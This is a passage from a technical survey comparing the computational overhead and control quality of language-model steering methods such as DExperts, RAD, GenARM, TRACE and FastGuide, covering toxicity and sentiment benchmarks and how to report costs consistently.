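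The scores for control add a third size. *LM-Switch* lists toxicity scores for DExperts that equal those Liu and colleagues report for small experts, but its scores for positive sentiment equal those for large experts. A reader who combines the tables would conclude that DExperts turns 36.4% of negative prompts positive at 1.98 times the base model's time, but the small experts that ran at that speed turned 31.6% positive. The error isn't huge, and it favours DExperts, so there is no reason to suspect that Han and colleagues chose the figures to flatter their own method.

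PPLM's parameter count is much further off. The table gives 124 million, the size of GPT-2 Small, a model PPLM doesn't need. PPLM's classifier has about 1,000 parameters. LM-Steer's 1.6 million is therefore well over a thousand times PPLM's count, rather than a seventy-eighth of it by the table's figures.

LM-Steer's own figure of 1.24× the base time is also hard to explain, because the method adds only 0.2% to the FLOPs. The implementation in the appendix uses one small matrix multiplication, a scaling and an addition per token. At 5 microseconds each, these three kernels would add 0.015 milliseconds. A 24% increase would be 1.1 milliseconds per token on Liu and colleagues' base time and 9 milliseconds on Zhang and Song's.

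The 1.24× figure for LM-Steer may reflect slow surrounding code or longer steered texts. Han and colleagues may also have divided their own V100 time by the 0.094 seconds from 2021, in which case the ratio compares two GPUs as much as two methods. Ordinary noise could also explain it, since Arora and colleagues measured 1.4× and 2.3× for two versions of DIRECTOR that do the same arithmetic. The figure is therefore not a reliable measure of LM-Steer itself. It is much safer to conclude that LM-Steer adds far less latency than GeDi and PPLM, because it runs no second model and no extra passes.

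### Conventions that change the result

Two careful papers can still publish different costs for the same method, because there are several accepted ways to count.

| Choice | Example | One way of counting | Another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| One helper or all of them | DExperts with medium experts | 355 million parameters | 710 million |
| With or without embeddings | GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 85 million |
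| With or without parts needed only for training | LM-Steer | 1.6 million | 3.3 million |
| Number of candidates scored | RAD on GPT-2 Large | 3.4× in FLOPs for 20 | 7.0× for 50 |
| Adapter merged or kept separate | Rank-8 adapter, 7-billion-parameter model | no added time | up to 15% |
| Text length | DGLM | 7.4× in time at 32 tokens | 1.7× at 256 |
| Point of comparison | GeDi on GPT-2 XL | 33 times as fast as PPLM | 1.6 times the base model's time |

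The number of parameters a method trains can be larger or smaller than the number it keeps in memory. Domain-adaptive pretraining, which trains the whole base model further on suitable text, changes all 774 million parameters of GPT-2 Large and adds nothing at generation time. DisCup's learned prompt has ten or so vectors, about 13,000 numbers. During training, Zhang and Song adjust the weights of a small LSTM that produces the vectors, rather than the vectors themselves, and use a full GPT-2 Small as the discriminator. Neither the LSTM nor the discriminator has to stay in memory once the prompt is finished. With GeDi and DExperts, everything the developer trains also has to be in memory whenever the model generates.

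Adapters leave even more room for choice, because the developer picks the rank. Han and colleagues trained low-rank adapters to reduce toxicity at ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64, and average maximum toxicity stayed between 0.351 and 0.365 with no clear trend. A paper that lists the adapter at rank 64 therefore reports eight times as many parameters as one that lists it at rank 8, for practically the same result.

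The number of candidates in RAD affects both cost and control. Deng and Raffel's cost estimate of 3.4× assumes 20 candidates, but their strongest sentiment result, turning 63.6% of negative prompts positive, used 50. The best result with 20 candidates, and so the one that matches the 3.4× estimate, was 53.2%. They also label their ratios a "relative increase in cost", but a method that adds no cost is listed as 1×, so 3.4× is the total cost and the increase is 2.4×.

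Times per response depend on how much the model writes. If steering takes 1.5 times as long per token but makes answers 20% shorter, each response takes 1.2 times as long. Both figures are correct, and an operator who pays for machine time may prefer the per-response figure, but it would change with a different set of prompts. Krause and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting seconds per token at a fixed length of 256 tokens. Liu and colleagues report the time for a continuation of at most 20 tokens, which leaves some uncertainty about how many tokens each method produced.

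For some methods, such as classifier-free guidance, batch size affects the measured overhead more than any other factor. Readers can't convert a ratio measured at one batch size to another batch size without knowing which resource was the bottleneck.

### Tokens and waiting time

Some papers on inference costs count generated tokens rather than FLOPs or seconds, which works badly for steering. GeDi, DExperts and RAD generate no tokens beyond those in the answer, so a token count gives them all a ratio of 1.0×, however many helper models they run. A token count also makes methods that write several answers and keep the best one look slower than they are.

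Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) treat the two costs separately in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*. They study how to use extra computation on mathematics problems, not how to steer style or sentiment, but their methods also combine a generator with a scoring model. In best-of-N, the generator writes N complete answers and the scorer picks one. In beam search, the generator extends several partial answers by one step, the scorer rates the extensions, and only the best continue to the next step.

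A model can generate the N answers in best-of-N as a batch, so the waiting time grows slowly with N. By Chen's timings for a batch of four, best-of-four would use four times the tokens in about 1.25 times the generation time, plus the time for scoring. Beam search has to wait for scores after every step, so it would take longer even with the same number of tokens.

Huang and colleagues express this as a utility for each strategy:

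utility = accuracy − λ_T × tokens − λ_L × latency,

where the two λ values set how much the operator minds each cost. Their system estimates the utility of every strategy for each new problem and picks the highest. When both penalties are low, it often chooses beam search, and it moves to cheaper methods as either penalty rises. With no penalty on tokens and little on latency, it reached nearly 50% accuracy at about 40 seconds per problem. A single combined cost would hide this choice, because an operator short of GPUs and a user waiting for an answer would set the penalties differently.

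Their token count still leaves out a large part of the computation, because the scorer outputs scores rather than tokens. The generator has 1.5 billion parameters and the scorer has 7 billion, so the scorer needs about 4.7 times as many FLOPs as the generator if it processes each generated token once. Their latency does include scoring. For steering methods with a helper model, FLOPs would be a better measure than tokens to report alongside latency.

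The paper's appendix is otherwise a good example to follow. Huang and colleagues name the GPU, an 80 GB A100, and the serving software. They set the batch size equal to the number of candidate answers, start the clock after the models have loaded, and time generation and scoring separately. They also found that a strategy's average cost predicted its cost on new problems well, which suggests that a short table of averages can be useful if the workload stays similar.

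### What a cost table should state

A reader needs at least the following to compare one steering method with another:

- the base model, and the number and size of any helper models;
- parameters trained and extra parameters held in memory, as separate figures;
- the settings that determine the amount of work, such as updates per token or candidates scored, which should be the same ones that produced the control scores;
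- FLOPs per token, with the passes counted;
- times in seconds for both the steered and the unsteered model, with the lengths of the prompt and the output;
- the GPU, the numerical precision, the software and the batch size, for each method if they differ;
- the source of any figure that comes from another paper.

Papers need to report times in seconds because a ratio alone doesn't show the baseline time. Readers can calculate the ratio themselves from two times. The comparison of PPLM's times above would have been impossible if Liu and colleagues and Zhang and Song had published only their ratios, 270× and 48×.

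For DExperts with small experts, most of the entries are already available:

| Item | DExperts, two GPT-2 Small beside GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 248 million |
| Extra parameters in memory | 248 million, or 32% of the base model |
| FLOPs per token | 1.24× |
| Time per text | 0.186 s, against 0.094 s for the base model |
| Output length | up to 20 tokens |
| GPU and software | one Quadro 6000, Hugging Face Transformers |
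| Numerical precision | not stated |
| Batch size | not stated |

The two missing entries are the ones that would show whether the base model's 0.094 seconds came from a batch.

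## Measured overhead on larger and newer models

Most steering research on models with 7 billion parameters or more targets general human preferences rather than sentiment or toxicity alone. The helper is then a reward model trained on pairs of answers that people have ranked, and it is often as large as the base model. The main timings usually compare steered methods with each other, so readers may have to calculate the overhead relative to the base model.

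### Expert pairs and full-sized reward models

Proxy-tuning (2024) applies the DExperts formula to large chat models. The expert is a small model trained to follow instructions, the anti-expert is the same model before that training, and the base model is a large model without that training. By calculation, adding an expert and an anti-expert of 7 billion parameters each to a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 raises FLOPs to 1.2× those of the base model alone and adds 28 GB of weights.

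If the three models run one after another, the time ratio should be between 1.2× and 1.8×. It should be near 1.2× when reading weights takes most of the time, and near 1.8× when launching layers takes most of the time, because the helpers add 64 layers to the base model's 80. With a 13-billion-parameter base model, the same two helpers would give a ratio of 2.1× to 2.6×.

ARGS (2024) follows RAD's procedure, but with a full-sized reward model that scores each candidate as if the answer ended there. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, ran ARGS with ten candidates and a reward model about the same size as the base model. Even with perfect caching, that takes 11 times the FLOPs of the base model alone. Responses took 14.05 seconds on average.

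Accuracy is a second problem, because an ordinary reward model learns only from complete answers and its scores for half-finished sentences can be inaccurate. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) found in *GenARM* that ARGS had difficulty generating long answers and that its output often turned into gibberish.

### Scoring every next token in one pass

The possible rewards form a table with one row for every possible text so far and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the reward for that text with that token added. RAD and ARGS compute one entry per candidate token. A model that could produce a whole row at once would need only one pass per generated token, however many candidates the program considers.

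*On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* presents such a version of RAD, called RAD-Q. Its reward for token v after text x is

h·w + h·We(v),

where h is the reward model's final hidden state after reading x, and e(v) is the output embedding of v. The vector w and the matrix W are learned. The first term scores the text so far, and the second estimates how much adding v would change the score. The second term has the same form as LM-Steer's adjustment, but h comes from a separate reward model rather than from the base model.

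This saves computation but limits the table's rank, which is the number of independent rows whose weighted sums can produce all the others. Every row is now h, a list of d numbers, multiplied by one fixed matrix, so the rank can't exceed d. For GPT-2 Small, d is 768, while the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. RAD has no such limit because each candidate passes through all the layers.

The limit matters when a rule depends on exact pairings. Suppose a text is acceptable only if each first name appears with one particular surname, and there are 1,024 such pairs. Each first name then needs its own pattern of scores. In a synthetic test of this kind, RAD's mean squared error was below 0.000005, while RAD-Q's stayed above 0.0001.

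Real training data can be fit with a much lower rank. Most partial texts in a dataset occur only once, so their rows have a single known entry, and filling each row with that value gives a table of rank 1. For the remaining rows, the paper searched for low-rank tables that match the known entries. A total rank of 256 was enough to reduce the mean squared error to 0.000034 for toxicity and 0.00034 for sentiment. RAD's learned scores also formed a table of rank below 768.

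The sparse rows are weak evidence about toxicity, since a low-rank matrix can fit almost any data with one observation per row. The measured rank of RAD's own scores is better evidence, though it describes what one model learned from those data. The paper warns that some toxic patterns may need a higher rank.

In the more informative generation tests, the paper used TinyLlama as the reward model for LLaMA 2. TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters and uses LLaMA 2's tokenizer, which avoids the vocabulary mismatch of the original RAD experiments. RAD-Q learned to reproduce the scores of a trained RAD model. An extra penalty kept the second term near zero for randomly chosen tokens, so that RAD-Q barely adjusts tokens it has no information about.

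In the table, toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model, and lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

| Base model | Strength β | RAD: toxicity | RAD: perplexity | RAD-Q: toxicity | RAD-Q: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | 50 | 0.162 | 22.6 | 0.181 | 23.2 |
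| LLaMA 2-7B | 100 | 0.123 | 27.7 | 0.142 | 25.3 |
| LLaMA 2-7B | 200 | 0.088 | 41.3 | 0.103 | 37.9 |
| LLaMA 2-13B | 50 | 0.169 | 23.7 | 0.188 | 23.6 |
| LLaMA 2-13B | 100 | 0.128 | 31.3 | 0.148 | 27.6 |
| LLaMA 2-13B | 200 | 0.091 | 48.1 | 0.108 | 36.9 |

At the same β, RAD-Q always removes less toxicity than RAD, but it usually raises perplexity less too, so comparing them at equal perplexity is fairer. Interpolating between the rows shows that RAD-Q at β = 100 matches RAD's toxicity almost exactly on both base models. At the other settings, the toxicity gaps are around 0.02 or less, and one favours RAD-Q. On GPT-2 Large, RAD-Q did better than RAD, its teacher, at steering sentiment. At the strongest setting with 20 candidates, it turned 55.3% of negative prompts positive at a perplexity of 20.1, compared with 53.0% at 28.4 for RAD.

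So the loss of accuracy is small, at least for these two attributes. The saving in arithmetic is large:

| Base model and reward model | RAD, 20 candidates | RAD-Q |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large with GPT-2 Small | 3.4× | about 1.1× |
| LLaMA 2-7B with TinyLlama | 4.1× | 1.16× |
| LLaMA 2-13B with TinyLlama | 2.7× | 1.08× |

These are calculated FLOP ratios. On an RTX A6000, RAD-Q also took less time per token than RAD, but the paper gives the times only in a plot. Both versions need to hold the whole reward model in memory, which takes about 2.2 GB for TinyLlama at 16 bits.

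### A language model as the reward model

Xu and colleagues reach one-pass scoring by a different route. Their method, GenARM, uses an ordinary language model as the reward model and defines the reward of an answer as its log-probability under that model:

reward(answer) = Σ log π_r(token | text so far).

The sum runs over the answer's tokens, so each token has its own reward, and one pass gives the rewards for the whole vocabulary. Training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and minimizes

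−log σ(β_r × [reward(preferred answer) − reward(rejected answer)]),

where σ is the sigmoid function and β_r is a scaling constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer's total pulls ahead of the other one. During generation, the program samples from

P(token) ∝ π_base(token) × π_r(token)^(1/β),

where a smaller β means stronger steering. This is close to DExperts with an expert and no anti-expert.

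Xu and colleagues prove that any reward function for complete answers has an equivalent log-probability form, even though probabilities have to sum to one. Adding the same constant to every answer's reward for a given prompt changes neither which answer is preferred nor the ideal steered distribution. Subtracting log Σ exp(r), summed over all possible answers, therefore converts a reward function r into a log-probability without changing either.

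The program differs from this theorem in two ways. Token-by-token sampling only approximates the ideal distribution, because rescaling the probabilities after every token isn't the same as rescaling once over complete answers. The theorem also assumes a model that can represent any distribution, but *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* argues that a real output layer has the same rank limit as RAD-Q. The limit is looser here because LLaMA 7B has a width of 4,096 instead of 768.

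Xu and colleagues timed GenARM against three other methods on one RTX A6000. The base model and the reward model each had 7 billion parameters, and every answer had 128 tokens. They then used GPT-4 to compare the methods' answers to 300 prompts. CARDS generates several short segments and uses the reward model to choose among them. Transfer-Q takes ten candidates for every token, continues each for 20 tokens, and scores the results.

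| Method | Time for 128 tokens | GenARM judged better | GenARM judged worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 7.28 s | | |
| ARGS | 7.74 s | 65% | 26% |
| CARDS | 87.09 s | 55% | 40% |
| Transfer-Q | 130.53 s | 66% | 28% |

The 6% gap between GenARM and ARGS is small given that ARGS would need 5.5 times as many FLOPs with ten candidates. When generating one text at a time, the chip can read the reward model's weights once for all ten candidates, so GenARM's one-pass scoring saves a single user very little time. It should save much more on a busy server. GenARM's clearer advantage in this test is the quality of its answers.

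The comparison has no unguided run, so it doesn't show how much slower generation is than with the base model alone. A slowdown of about 2× is a reasonable estimate, since both models have the same shape and run in sequence. GenARM took 57 milliseconds per token. Reading both models' weights at 16 bits takes at least 36 milliseconds at the card's bandwidth of 768 GB per second.

That overhead would be avoidable in this set-up, because Xu and colleagues made the reward model by training a low-rank adapter on the same model they steered. One copy of the weights could serve both roles, with the adapter switched on for only one of the two sequences in a batch. This would save nearly 14 GB and bring the time closer to that of classifier-free guidance with batched prompts.

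A developer could also train the base model itself instead of steering it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with ranked pairs, and the resulting adapter can be merged into the model so that it adds no time. GenARM won 48% of the comparisons against DPO and lost 45%, so at 7 billion parameters it gives answers of roughly the same quality but takes about twice as long. GenARM's advantage is that the strength of steering, or the balance between several reward models, can change from one request to the next.

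The case for GenARM is stronger with a large base model. Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to steer Tulu2-70B, which takes 1.1× the FLOPs of running the base model alone. This closed more than 70% of the gap in win rate between the plain 70-billion-parameter model and its DPO version, without training the large model. To balance helpfulness against harmlessness, they used two reward models with a 65-billion-parameter base model, which takes about 1.2× the FLOPs.

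Xu and colleagues also compared GenARM with choosing the best of 16 complete answers, and GenARM did better at all three base-model sizes. They say the 16 answers take 16 times the inference time, which is right for the number of tokens but overstates the waiting time if the answers are generated as a batch.

### Looking ahead with a hidden Markov model

All these helpers are neural networks trained to predict how an unfinished text will turn out. TRACE (2025) replaces that prediction with an exact calculation on a much simpler model of language.

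The simpler model is a hidden Markov model (HMM). It assumes that the text passes through a series of hidden states, where each state depends only on the previous one and each token depends only on the current state. *TRACE Back from the Future* uses 4,096 states. A developer trains the HMM once, on text sampled from the base model, and can then reuse it for any attribute.

For each attribute, the developer also fits a simple classifier. It assigns every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1, then multiplies the weights of a text's tokens to estimate the probability that the text has the attribute. An insult might have a weight of 0.1 and "table" a weight close to 1.

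Because both parts are so simple, the program can average over every possible continuation without generating any. It works backwards from the end of the text. For a state z with some number of tokens still to come, the expected product of the future weights is

E(z) = Σ p(z′ | z) × [Σ p(token | z′) × weight(token)] × E′(z′),

where the outer sum runs over the possible next states z′, the inner one runs over the vocabulary, and E′ is the same quantity with one token fewer to come. At the end of the text, it equals 1. These values don't depend on the prompt, so the program can calculate them once and store them. During generation, it updates the probabilities of the hidden states after each token and uses the stored values to adjust the base model's next-token distribution.

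Suppose an HMM has two states, calm and angry, with invented expected future weights of 0.9 and 0.4. After one candidate token, the HMM assigns 90% probability to the calm state, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. After another, it assigns only 20%, which gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50. The second token's probability relative to the first therefore falls by about 40%, even if neither token is offensive in itself.

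TRACE took about 1.1 times as long as the base model when generating one text at a time. This is among the lowest measured overheads for methods with a separate helper, but the tests used GPT-2 Large and Gemma-2B, which both have well under 7 billion parameters.

The HMM also adds substantial memory. It stores a 4,096 × 4,096 table for the states and a 4,096 × vocabulary-size table for the tokens. For GPT-2 Large, the two tables hold 223 million parameters, or 29% of the base model's count. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so its HMM would have over a billion parameters, around 40% of the base model's count. The time ratio is probably lower than the memory ratio because the HMM needs only a few large operations per token, while GPT-2 Large launches hundreds of small ones. On faster serving software, where the base model is idle for less time between kernels, the time overhead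 for GPT-2 Large could rise towards 29%. For Llama-3-8B, an HMM with the same number of states would be about 7% of the base model's size, though a larger model might need more states.

Distillation takes time before steering can begin. For GPT-2 Large on one RTX A6000, generating 10 million samples took 18 hours and training the HMM took another 2 hours. Fitting an attribute classifier afterwards took 10 seconds or less. For 76 fictional and historical characters, it took about 3 seconds each.

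Whether 20 hours is a lot depends on how many tokens the model will generate. Zhang and Song measured 39 milliseconds per token for GPT-2 Large on the same kind of card. At that speed, TRACE would save about 35 milliseconds per token compared with a method that doubles generation time, recovering the 20 hours after roughly 2 million tokens. Sampling from a 7-billion-parameter model should take about nine times as long, or a week on the same card. A developer could shorten this by using fewer samples. On Gemma-2B, an HMM trained on 1 million samples reduced average maximum toxicity from 0.359 to 0.195, and one trained on 10 million reduced it to 0.189.

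The simple classifier is the method's weakest part because it gives a word the same weight in every context. Its cross-entropy error against reference toxicity scores was 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier. TRACE still cut GPT-2 Large's average maximum toxicity from 0.385 to 0.187. Word choice probably accounts for much of what toxicity scorers detect, so an attribute that depends on how words combine, such as sarcasm, should be harder to control than toxicity.

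The paper's comparison with other methods needs some care because it took the time ratios for GeDi, DExperts and PPLM from older work, and its 40× for PPLM doesn't match the 270× that its stated source implies. It also lists prompting at about 3×, which is much higher than the overhead of reading a cached prompt. That figure probably includes processing a long prompt with worked examples before a short answer.

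### Reusing guidance in diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer that is all blanks and fills them in over many steps. Developers can steer it with gradients from a reward model. After each new token, the program builds a provisional complete answer, runs the reward model forwards and backwards, and uses the gradient to adjust the probabilities for the remaining blanks. As with PPLM, the backward passes require a lot of computation.

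Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *FastGuide*, found that the program could skip some work by safely reusing one gradient for several tokens, as long as the diffusion model was already confident about those positions. Reusing the diffusion model's own predictions did much more harm. Steering also made two tokens chosen at the same time more likely to clash, for example by belonging to different phrasings of the same sentence. They checked the two most confident tokens at 64 points in each answer, and the average number of clashing pairs per answer rose from 1.04 without guidance to 2.47 with it.

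FastGuide computes the gradient once for a group of up to eight positions, then fills them one at a time. Between tokens, it updates the diffusion model's predictions with a partial pass that recalculates only a few positions near the one it just filled and the next one. If the model's confidence in its best choice for a position is below 50%, FastGuide leaves that position blank for a later step.

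The tests used Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters, answers of 128 tokens, and an A5000 GPU. FastGuide was up to 4.4 times faster than sequential guidance, which computes a new gradient for every token. That baseline is itself steered, so 4.4× is not a comparison with the base model. The times for the unguided model lead to a different ratio:

| Model and benchmark | Unguided | Sequential guidance | FastGuide | Speedup over sequential guidance | FastGuide's time relative to unguided |
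|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B, JudgeBench | 10.8 s | 37.3 s | 9.6 s | 3.9× | 0.9× |
| Dream-7B, RM-Bench | 6.3 s | 22.9 s | 6.2 s | 3.7× | 1.0× |
| Dream-7B, Reward-Bench-2 | 5.5 s | 20.4 s | 7.3 s | 2.8× | 1.3× |
| LLaDA-8B, JudgeBench | 11.8 s | 45.3 s | 10.3 s | 4.4× | 0.9× |
| LLaDA-8B, RM-Bench | 6.6 s | 24.9 s | 6.5 s | 3.8× | 1.0× |
| LLaDA-8B, Reward-Bench-2 | 6.1 s | 26.9 s | 7.3 s | 3.7× | 1.2× |

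Some of these ratios are below 1× because FastGuide filled about four to seven blanks per step, while the unguided model filled one. In those cases, filling more blanks per step saved more time than the gradients added. An unguided model that fills four blanks per step takes only 1.4 to 3.0 seconds, and FastGuide takes 3.4 to 5.2 times as long. But filling four blanks at a time badly damages the unguided answers, so this comparison unfairly favors the unguided model. The best baseline would be FastGuide's own procedure with the gradients switched off, which the main results don't include.

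FastGuide also improves quality less than sequential guidance does. For each prompt, Thaker and colleagues generated four answers with every method and recorded the highest reward. On RM-Bench with Dream-7B, this was 4.41 without guidance, 5.42 with sequential guidance and 4.70 with FastGuide, so FastGuide kept 29% of the improvement. Across the six tests in the table, the share ranges from 16% to 82%. A separate judge model rated the answers from 1 to 5, and FastGuide's scores were always within 0.05 points of the unguided model's. If the aim is better answers in general, sampling four without guidance and keeping the best one does nearly as well as FastGuide.

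FastGuide helps more when the reward model is larger. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model running on a second GPU, Dream-7B took 88.1 seconds to produce an answer with sequential guidance and 17.9 seconds with FastGuide, a 4.9× speedup. FastGuide still took 1.6 times as long as the unguided model.

The partial passes also reduce FLOPs more than they reduce time. Each takes about 4% of the FLOPs of a full pass, but replacing full passes with partial ones made FastGuide only 1.21 times faster when it generated one answer at a time, because the chip still had to read all the weights. With four answers in a batch, it was 1.89 times faster.

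### Steering and speculative decoding

Ordinary language models write from left to right, so they can't fill blanks in groups. Speculative decoding gives them a similar way to handle several tokens per pass, by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to check. Thaker and colleagues list a 2025 method, reward-guided speculative decoding, among methods that spread a reward model's computation over several tokens. These methods use the reward to choose or reject pieces of text, not to supply a gradient. Working in pieces doesn't guarantee speed, since CARDS also does so and took twelve times as long as GenARM.

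One-pass reward models should combine well with drafting. If the small model drafts four tokens, the reward model can score the whole vocabulary at all four positions in a single pass, just as the base model does. With RAD and 20 candidates per position, the reward model would have to process 80 candidates.

The larger difficulty is that the draft may not match the steered text. A draft model that knows nothing of the steering will propose tokens that the steered distribution makes unlikely, and the check will reject more of them. If each drafted token has an independent chance a of passing the check, and the model drafts n at a time, one round produces on average

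(1 − a^(n+1)) / (1 − a) tokens.

As a hypothetical example, speculative decoding with four drafted tokens and an 80% acceptance rate produces an average of 3.36 tokens per round. If steering lowered the acceptance rate to 60%, the average would fall to 2.31, and generation would take 1.46 times as long even if the reward model took no time. An overhead measured without speculative decoding may therefore not hold on a server that uses it. Steering the draft model as well would recover some of the loss, though each draft would take more computation.

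### When controlled decoding doesn't help

Controlled decoding also avoids running a full reward model on every candidate. The developer samples several answers to each training prompt, scores them with the reward model, and trains a separate function to predict the final reward from the text so far and the next token. In Wang and colleagues' version, this function uses the base model's last hidden state, so the reward model doesn't have to run during generation.

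Wang and colleagues tested controlled decoding and ARGS on two base models and two sets of prompts, HH-RLHF and SHP. The figures are average rewards. The two base models had different reward models, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Base model and prompts | Unsteered | Controlled decoding | ARGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.26 |
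| Llama3-8B-Instruct, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | no improvement | 1.87 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, SHP | 1.62 | no improvement | 2.97 |

On Llama3-8B-Instruct, controlled decoding added work to every token and brought no improvement. Wang and colleagues left its scores out of the main table and attributed the failure to controlled decoding itself, since it appeared before they made any changes. ARGS steered the model towards higher rewards on the same prompts, so controlled decoding's trained function may not have learned which next tokens lead to better answers. This is one implementation, trained on ten sampled answers per prompt, and it did work on Qwen3-8B, so the result doesn't show that the method fails in general. But a developer can't assume that a predictor that takes little compute will work on a new base model because it worked on another.

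ARGS has an advantage in this comparison because the same reward model guides its choices and produces the final score. Some of its lead may reflect answers that score well with that model rather than better answers.

Wang and colleagues contribute a way to change the rewards while leaving the procedure the same. For each prompt, they calculate a threshold, then push rewards above it towards a fixed maximum and rewards below it towards zero. In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. If a user's rewards are 1 for the slanted answer and 2 for the neutral one, steering raises the neutral answer's share only to 23%. With rewards of 0 and 3, it rises to 69%.

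Applying the adjustment to ARGS raised the average reward in all four tests, for example from 2.97 to 3.29 on Llama3-8B-Instruct with SHP prompts. Finding the thresholds took about 0.03 seconds per 128-token answer, or 0.2% of the 14.05 seconds that ARGS needed. For controlled decoding, the adjustment happens before training, so it adds no time to generation. It raised the average reward on Qwen3-8B from 3.09 to 3.23 with HH-RLHF prompts and from 3.10 to 3.37 with SHP prompts.

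## Whether lighter methods control text as well as heavier ones

Learned prompts and small edits at the output layer add much less computation than helper models that run at every token. Most of the evidence on whether these lighter methods steer as well comes from two tests on GPT-2 Large, one for toxicity and one for sentiment. For larger and newer models, a plain written instruction is another method to compare.

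### The toxicity and sentiment tests

Liu and colleagues designed the versions of both tests that later papers copied. The toxicity test uses 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from web pages. The model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and the Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier from Google, scores each continuation from 0 to 1. Average maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or above. They measure fluency by perplexity under GPT-2 XL.

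The sentiment test sorts prompts by how many of 25 continuations from unsteered GPT-2 Large are positive. Negative prompts have none, neutral prompts have 12 or 13, and positive prompts have 24 or 25. Steering is hard when it goes against the prompt, for example when the model must continue a negative opening positively. A classifier that researchers can download and run themselves, unlike the Perspective API, labels the results.

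Human readers notice less difference than these scores suggest. In the API's scoring, DExperts cut toxicity probability from 52% to 13%. But when people compared pairs of continuations, they rated DExperts less toxic than plain GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than the reverse. The two results are compatible because most continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless, while the API measure depends on the worst of 25 continuations. Liu and colleagues also warn that toxicity classifiers overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions minority groups.

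### Small experts against large ones

DExperts offers an unusually clean comparison, because the size of the two helper models changes and almost everything else stays the same.

| Helpers beside GPT-2 Large | Time ratio | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity in the toxicity test | Negative prompts turned positive | Positive prompts turned negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0× | 0.527 | 25.5 | 0% | 0.9% |
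| Two GPT-2 Small | 2.0× | 0.302 | 38.2 | 31.6% | 54.8% |
| Two GPT-2 Medium | 2.6× | 0.307 | 32.5 | 33.2% | 59.8% |
| Two GPT-2 Large | 3.6× | 0.314 | 32.4 | 36.4% | 64.0% |

(The last two columns count continuations, averaged over prompts.)

The small experts control toxicity slightly better than the large ones, though their text is less fluent. For sentiment, each increase in size improves control, but only when the prompt has the opposite sentiment to the target. On neutral prompts, all three sizes produce about 94% positive text. An operator who mainly wants to avoid toxic text can therefore use the small experts, which train in about 3 hours, compared with 16 for the large ones.

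More computation doesn't always give more control. The version with only a large anti-expert takes slightly longer than the one with two medium experts, yet it turns just 4.4% of negative prompts positive. Steering away from negative text evidently does little to make the output positive. PPLM, by far the slowest method, reduced toxicity only from 0.527 to 0.520, although Liu and colleagues could do very little tuning for it.

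Helper models have an advantage over the lightest methods because they need only the base model's output, while a learned prompt or an edited output layer needs access to the model itself. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's API, which gave the probabilities of only the top 100 tokens, and cut its average maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293.

### RAD, retrained models and a moving toxicity score

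Deng and Raffel report that RAD matches methods that retrain the base model, which would be impressive for a method that leaves the weights alone. To check this, one has to deal with a change in the scorer. Google updates the Perspective API over time, so the same text can receive a different score a year later. Deng and Raffel therefore had the API score the older methods' outputs again in May and June 2023:

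| Method on GPT-2 Large | Score in the 2021 paper | Score in 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.527 | 0.384 | −27% |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.376 | −28% |
| Domain-adaptive pretraining | 0.428 | 0.270 | −37% |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.242 | −33% |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 0.201 | −36% |

The ranking stays the same, but every score falls by about a third. Toxicity probability falls even more, from 12.8% to 2.1% for DExperts, because many texts that used to score just above 0.5 now score below it. Scores from before and after the change are therefore not comparable.

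With 20 candidates per token, RAD reached 0.148 at a steering strength of 100 and 0.114 at 200. The retrained models were PPO, which uses reinforcement learning, and Quark, which fine-tunes on examples labelled by how desirable they are. PPO is listed at 0.218 and Quark at 0.196, but these scores come from a 2022 paper. Deng and Raffel didn't rescore them because both models had trained against the API's old scores, and training against the new API would have produced different models.

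If the 2022 scores fell by the same 27–37% as the others, PPO would score roughly 0.14–0.16 and Quark 0.12–0.14. RAD would still match both, so the claim probably holds, but RAD would lose most of its lead. It would also need a slightly higher perplexity than Quark's 12.5 to match them.

RAD's lead in fluency over DExperts is harder to judge. The paper lists a perplexity of 13.7 for RAD at strength 100 and 32.4 for DExperts, but the DExperts figure comes from the 2021 paper. The two papers seem to have calculated perplexity or sampled text differently, since unsteered GPT-2 has a perplexity of 11.3 in this paper and 25.5 in the 2021 one. Sampling from only 20 candidates also lowers perplexity, regardless of how good the steering is.

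The control is weaker on larger models. With GPT-2 Small still scoring the text, a strength of 100 reduced LLaMA 65B's toxicity from 0.337 to 0.232, or 31%, compared with 61% on GPT-2 Large. Doubling the strength lowered it to 0.197. The calculated overhead on the 65B model is 3%, compared with 3.4× on GPT-2 Large, but the effect is also clearly smaller.

### DisCup: moving the discriminator into training

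FUDGE and RAD pay for their scoring model at every token. Zhang and Song pay for it once, in advance. DisCup's product is a soft prompt of ten to twelve learned vectors. Training works as follows:

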